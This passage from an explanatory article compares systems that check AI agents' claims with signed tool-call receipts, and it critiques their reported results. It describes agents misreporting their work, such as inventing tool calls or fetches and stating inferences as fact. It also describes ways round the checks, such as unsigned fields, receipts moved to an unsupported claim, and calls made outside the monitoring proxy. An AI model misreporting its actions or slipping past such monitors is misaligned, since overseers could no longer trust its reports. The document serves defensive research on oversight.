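| Comparison | "Our patients resemble those in the trial" | The comparison is valid |
| External source | "A 2021 trial found a 31% reduction" | The agent fetched the source |
| Absence | "The search found no trials in children" | The tool returned no results |
| Ungrounded | "Patients like reminders" | Nothing, so it flags the claim |

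The labels show a user that a claim is an inference without the system having to judge whether it is true. But they depend on the model adding them. Basu reports that Claude added them to about 92% of its answers, GPT-4 to 88% and open models to 85%. NabaOS treats an answer without labels as entirely ungrounded.

Some agents make tool calls that the runtime can't monitor, so there are no receipts to check. For these agents, NabaOS opens every URL they cited, repeats any calculations, and looks for impossible dates. This adds 200–500 milliseconds, compared with less than 15 for checking receipts. Opening a URL can reveal that the page is missing or has different content, but not whether the agent ever opened it.

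### Problems with the NabaOS results

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 artificial scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained a planted fault, with 200 scenarios for each of six fault types.

| Planted fault | Share NabaOS caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
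| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference stated as a fact | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six equally large types average 87.2%, while those for the four languages average 90.8%. Both breakdowns cover the same 1,200 scenarios, so their averages should agree, but the gap amounts to about 44 scenarios. Each type has 200 scenarios, so a single run can only give a rate that is a multiple of 0.5%, and none of the six reported rates is a multiple of 0.5%. They could be averages of several runs, but Basu doesn't describe any repeats.

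It's also unclear why only 94.2% of the invented tool calls were caught. Each had an ID that matched no receipt, so a lookup should have caught them all.

We probably can't learn much about receipts from the 78.4% rate for invented sources. Basu attributes the low rate to opening the URLs again, which fails when a site blocks the request or the page has changed. A runtime that records every fetch only has to search its records for the cited URL.

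The signature has a gap as well. The published formula is

HMAC-SHA256(id | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, key)

Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the formula includes neither the count nor the extracted facts. If a search for trials found nothing, somebody with access to the stored receipt could change the count from 0 to 3 and the signature would still match. The model has no such access, so this matters little as long as receipts stay inside one trusted runtime, but it matters much more when a receipt is sent to another agent. A receiver who also had the raw output could check it against the signed hash and count the results, but signing every field would be simpler.

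### Who makes the receipt

NabaOS keeps the signing key from the model but not from whoever runs the software. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) points out that NabaOS's receipts therefore give no protection against an operator who is dishonest or has been hacked. Later designs move the signing further away from the agent.

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts a separate program between the agent and its tools to sign a receipt for every call. The program works with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It signs with a private key, which it removes from the environment of the tools it starts. Each receipt ties the tool's name and exact arguments to a hash of the output. It also records whether the call ran and whether it succeeded, so refused requests and crashes look different from successes. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous ones,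 so deleting an entry from the middle would break the chain. In Maxwell's tests, the program classified all 40 calls correctly and rejected all 200 altered receipts.

Epistemic Guard then uses a small language model to compare the agent's reply with the receipts. It looks for statements that the agent has done something, such as saving a file, and checks that the receipts show a successful call with the same target. On a benchmark of 250 replies, it caught 97% of the false statements and wrongly flagged 10% of the other replies. In a live test of 60 replies, it caught 25 of the 26 false ones but also flagged 13 of the 34 true ones. Without receipts, it would have flagged 24 of those 34. If only 4% of replies were false, as in the example list of references in the previous section, about nine in ten flags would be wrong at the live test's error rates.

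This check would miss an invented reference. A sentence that cites a nonexistent trial doesn't claim that the agent did anything, so Epistemic Guard would let it through without requiring a receipt. A program could still search the receipts for a fetch of the cited DOI.

Epistemic Guard's restrictions on long-term memory are more relevant to references, because agents reuse what they have saved. The program assigns everything an agent wants to save to one of seven categories. It accepts five, including statements by the user and verified tool results, and refuses the other two, which are the model's own prose and untrusted text from tools or web pages. In tests, it accepted all 200 permitted entries and blocked all 100 forbidden ones. However, half of the forbidden entries were already labeled as model prose and the other half had forged signatures, so the tests did not measure whether entries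 get the right labels.

Before saving a claim from the web, Epistemic Guard also estimates the number of independent sources. It groups pages with nearly the same wording, so three copies of a news agency's story count as one source. The grouping worked for every set of copies that were identical or had about 15% of their words changed, for 40% of sets with 30% changed, and for none with 45% changed. A language model that summarises a page usually changes more than that, so the method wouldn't recognise several agents' summaries of one page as a single source. Comparing the agents' receipts might reveal the shared source, because all the agents would have fetched the same address.

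Figuera's own design, Sello, goes furthest by having the service that receives the request sign the receipt. For a paper, that service would be the publisher's website. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge a record of opening the paper without the service's help. Making a receipt takes about half a millisecond, but by Figuera's account no service had adopted Sello, and services have no particular reason to.

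Figuera considers missing receipts the most fundamental security gap, because an agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no trace. This is less of a problem for references, because an agent that wants credit for opening a paper has to produce a receipt. If most publishers took part, a missing receipt would be a warning. Encryption may be the bigger obstacle, because the service signs the encrypted version, and an owner who passes on a decrypted copy can't easily prove to another owner's agent that it matches what was signed.

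Some AI companies already sign parts of what their models produce, but mainly for their own use. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), two of four vendors offer such signatures. When a developer sends a block of reasoning back to Anthropic, the signature lets Anthropic confirm that the block came from Claude. Another company's agent couldn't use that signature to check which pages Claude had opened.

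### Tying a claim to the passage behind it

An agent can attach a genuine receipt to a claim that the source doesn't support. For example, the search agent might open a real page on appointment reminders and attach the receipt for that page to the invented 31% figure. Checking the receipt alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because the page exists and the agent did open it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address part of this by sealing the claim and its evidence together. Their software hashes the log of everything the agent did up to its answer, and then computes a second hash:

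D = H(label ‖ log hash ‖ claim hash ‖ position of the claim ‖ evidence hash ‖ manifest hash)

The label is a fixed string that identifies this type of record. The evidence part covers the document, the exact passage and its location. The manifest identifies the run and the version of the sources. If someone moves the receipt to another sentence, another run or a newer version of the page, at least one part changes and D no longer matches.

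The researchers tried 1,280 such swaps, and the software detected 1,275. It's unclear why a comparison of hashes would miss any. They also tested simpler records that stored the citation and the log separately, linked only by a shared run number. With these, the check caught 23% of the cases in which a receipt had been moved to a different claim, compared with 99% for the combined hash. A list of sources and a log of the agent's calls are therefore not enough unless something connects each sentence to its own source.

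These records are unsigned, so anyone who can rewrite the whole record can also recompute every hash. Hu and colleagues therefore have to trust the software that records the run. They suggest adding a signed log where trusting it is unsafe.

They also found that a valid record is weak evidence that the source supports the claim. Human annotators judged 384 pairs of claims and passages. A check that accepted every claim with a valid record accepted 180 of the 192 unsupported ones. A simple filter required at least half of the claim's words to appear in the passage, along with all its numbers, names and dates, and rejected pairs with opposites such as "before" and "after". It accepted only 14 of the unsupported claims, but it also rejected 28 of the 192 supported ones.

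*TRACER* (2026) describes a simpler way to connect a sentence to its source. The model has to give each sentence the ID of a tool call and an exact quotation from that call's output. Ordinary software can then search the output for the quotation, and it won't find an invented one. The model also has to state whether the sentence quotes the source, shortens it or infers something from it. The clinic's 620 appointments would be an inference, and the quotation would have to include the figures it was inferred from.

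*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second agent to check the first agent's work after it finishes. The system, Sauron, checks whether an agent met a list of requirements, such as consulting a particular account before reporting a total. One model searches the log and the final files and proposes findings, each with a pointer to its evidence. A separate checker then opens that evidence. Software compares exact values, and a model that sees only the finding and the cited passage assesses anything that needs interpretation. The verdict comes with a receipt, which here means a list of the evidence behind it.

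The researchers made 637 pairs of agent runs, with a planted fault in one run of each pair. Sauron detected 97% of the faulty runs and flagged 2% of the clean ones. The next-best method, which had the full log, detected 84% and flagged 13%. Real errors were harder to find. In two sets of recorded agent runs with 841 annotated errors, Sauron located an average of 73% of each run's errors in one set and 43% in the other.

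Access to the log seems to have mattered most. In a smaller test, Sauron's accuracy score of 0.96 fell by 0.15 when it could see only the final files, and by 0.03 when it stopped rechecking its findings. This is a good reason to give the log to whoever checks the work. But Sauron does not verify the log, so an altered one could mislead it. It also costs far more than checking a signature. In the fault test, each run took about 30 seconds and cost about $0.21.

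### Older standards for recording origins

Other fields developed similar records long before language models used tools. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, provides a common vocabulary for describing where data came from, but it doesn't require anyone to sign the description. It distinguishes entities, activities and the agents responsible for them. In the clinic's case, a web page would be an entity, fetching it would be an activity, and the search agent would be an agent in PROV's sense.

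in-toto, from 2019, adds signatures for software. A project's owner signs a plan of the steps for building a program and of who may carry out each one. Every step then produces a signed record with hashes of the files that went in and came out. If the output of one step doesn't match the input of the next, somebody changed the files in between. A pipeline of agents could work in much the same way, with the hash of the search agent's report in both its own record and the analyst's.

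C2PA is a standard for attaching signed statements about origin to photos, videos and other media. These statements are useless if a website strips them from the file. Receipts are also useless if an agent leaves them out when it summarises a report.

Agents have no settled equivalent yet. Several people have proposed receipt formats, including xkumakichi (2026) in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*. That draft records who acted, who delegated the task, which tool they used and whether it worked. The caller can also sign the record, which makes it harder for one side to change its account later.

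### What a valid receipt leaves open

A signed record can be genuine even when the information it records is false. Suppose a published paper lists the invented reminder trial among its references, and the search agent opens that paper. The receipt is genuine, the page contains the DOI, and an exact quotation from the reference list would pass TRACER's check. The next agent has to notice that the receipt is for a paper that cites the trial, not for the trial itself. A receipt can also be genuine when a tool returns wrong data, as Basu and Maxwell both acknowledge. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) makes a similar point about reports of software flaws, where a signature proves who submitted a report but not that the flaw exists.

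An agent can also open a page without reading the whole source. The fetch may have returned only a paywall notice, or the runtime may have cut off the end of a long paper before the model saw it. A saved copy of exactly what the model received would show this, but a hash of the output alone would not.

A receipt may be missing even though the agent opened the source. Epistemic Guard records only the calls that go through it, so an agent that can also run its own commands can download a paper without leaving a receipt. A public log might also return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and Figuera notes that each of the ten would still pass every check. Unless the next agent can confirm that the record is complete, it can't treat a missing receipt as proof that the source was never opened.

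A complete record would also show what the agent opened but did not cite. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, lists omitted evidence among the conditions that current systems often confuse with one another. If the search agent had opened a real trial that found no benefit and cited only a favourable one, every citation could still be accurate. Only the receipt for the uncited trial would reveal the omission, so a reviewer needs the full list of calls, not just the receipts attached to claims.

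Finally, people and agents who later rely on a reference can't use a receipt that stays on the first agent's computer. The other agents may belong to other organisations, and *A2A-CaseVerify* (2026) considers disputes that arise after both the agents and their original logs have become unavailable. In *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026), a later check can rely only on evidence that somebody issued and kept at the time, so software can't replace a missing receipt afterwards.

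### What a hand-off has to carry

For the next agent to check a cited claim without trusting the previous one's prose, the hand-off needs at least the following.

| Item | What the next agent can check |
|---|---|
| The claim, with its own number | Which statement the evidence belongs to |
| The full reference, with the identifier in a separate field | The work exists and its record matches |
| The tool, the exact request, the outcome and the time | The agent requested this source and received it |
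| The passage behind the claim | The source supports the claim |
| The text the tool returned, or a link to a saved copy, with its hash | The passage is really in the source |
| The numbers of any claims used to work this one out | Which figures to withdraw if an earlier claim fails |
| A public-key signature over all of these, with the signer's name and a run number | Nobody has changed the items or moved them from another run |

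The request should be in plain text. Many receipts contain only a hash of it, which protects private data, but a citation is public anyway and the next agent needs to see what the first one requested. The saved text is needed because web pages change, and a fresh copy will often have a different hash even if the relevant passage is the same. If copyright prevents sharing the full text, the runtime can confirm that the passage occurs in it before signing, but the receiver then has to trust the runtime's check.

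In the clinic's pipeline, the 31% figure would be claim 1 and the 620 appointments would be claim 2, with a note that claim 2 depends on claim 1. If the program finds that the DOI fetch failed, it can withdraw both claims. The reviewer could do the same at the end, even if the writer had dropped the citation from the page of advice.

Ordinary software should copy these fields, because models sometimes damage them. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026), small open models passed claims through five stages, with the source, evidence and history in separate fields. The study tested unsupported claims, not references. When the same model handled every stage, 84–94% of the outputs at each stage kept all the fields intact. If the failures were independent, about 60% of the records would survive all five stages intact. The true figure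 may be higher, since some models probably failed much more often than others.

The fields did help preserve the claims. After five stages, 97% still had their original meaning, compared with 63% when the agents passed on only text. Part of the gain may come from the format, because giving the claim its own field encourages a model to copy it. That would help in a real pipeline too, but it would preserve invented claims just as well.

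The signature, the identifier, the outcome and the quotation are quick to check. Hu and colleagues' software verifies a record in about half a millisecond. A model or a person is needed only to judge whether the passage supports the claim, and can do so after the quicker checks have removed the citations that fail.

The next agent also needs a rule for citations without a fetch receipt. In Singha Roy and colleagues' test, rejecting them all would have removed 98% of Claude Sonnet 5's citations, most of which probably pointed to real pages. A better rule would label each source as opened, seen only as a snippet, or having no record. An agent could then open the sources in the last two groups itself, starting with those that later calculations depend on, and sign a new receipt for each.
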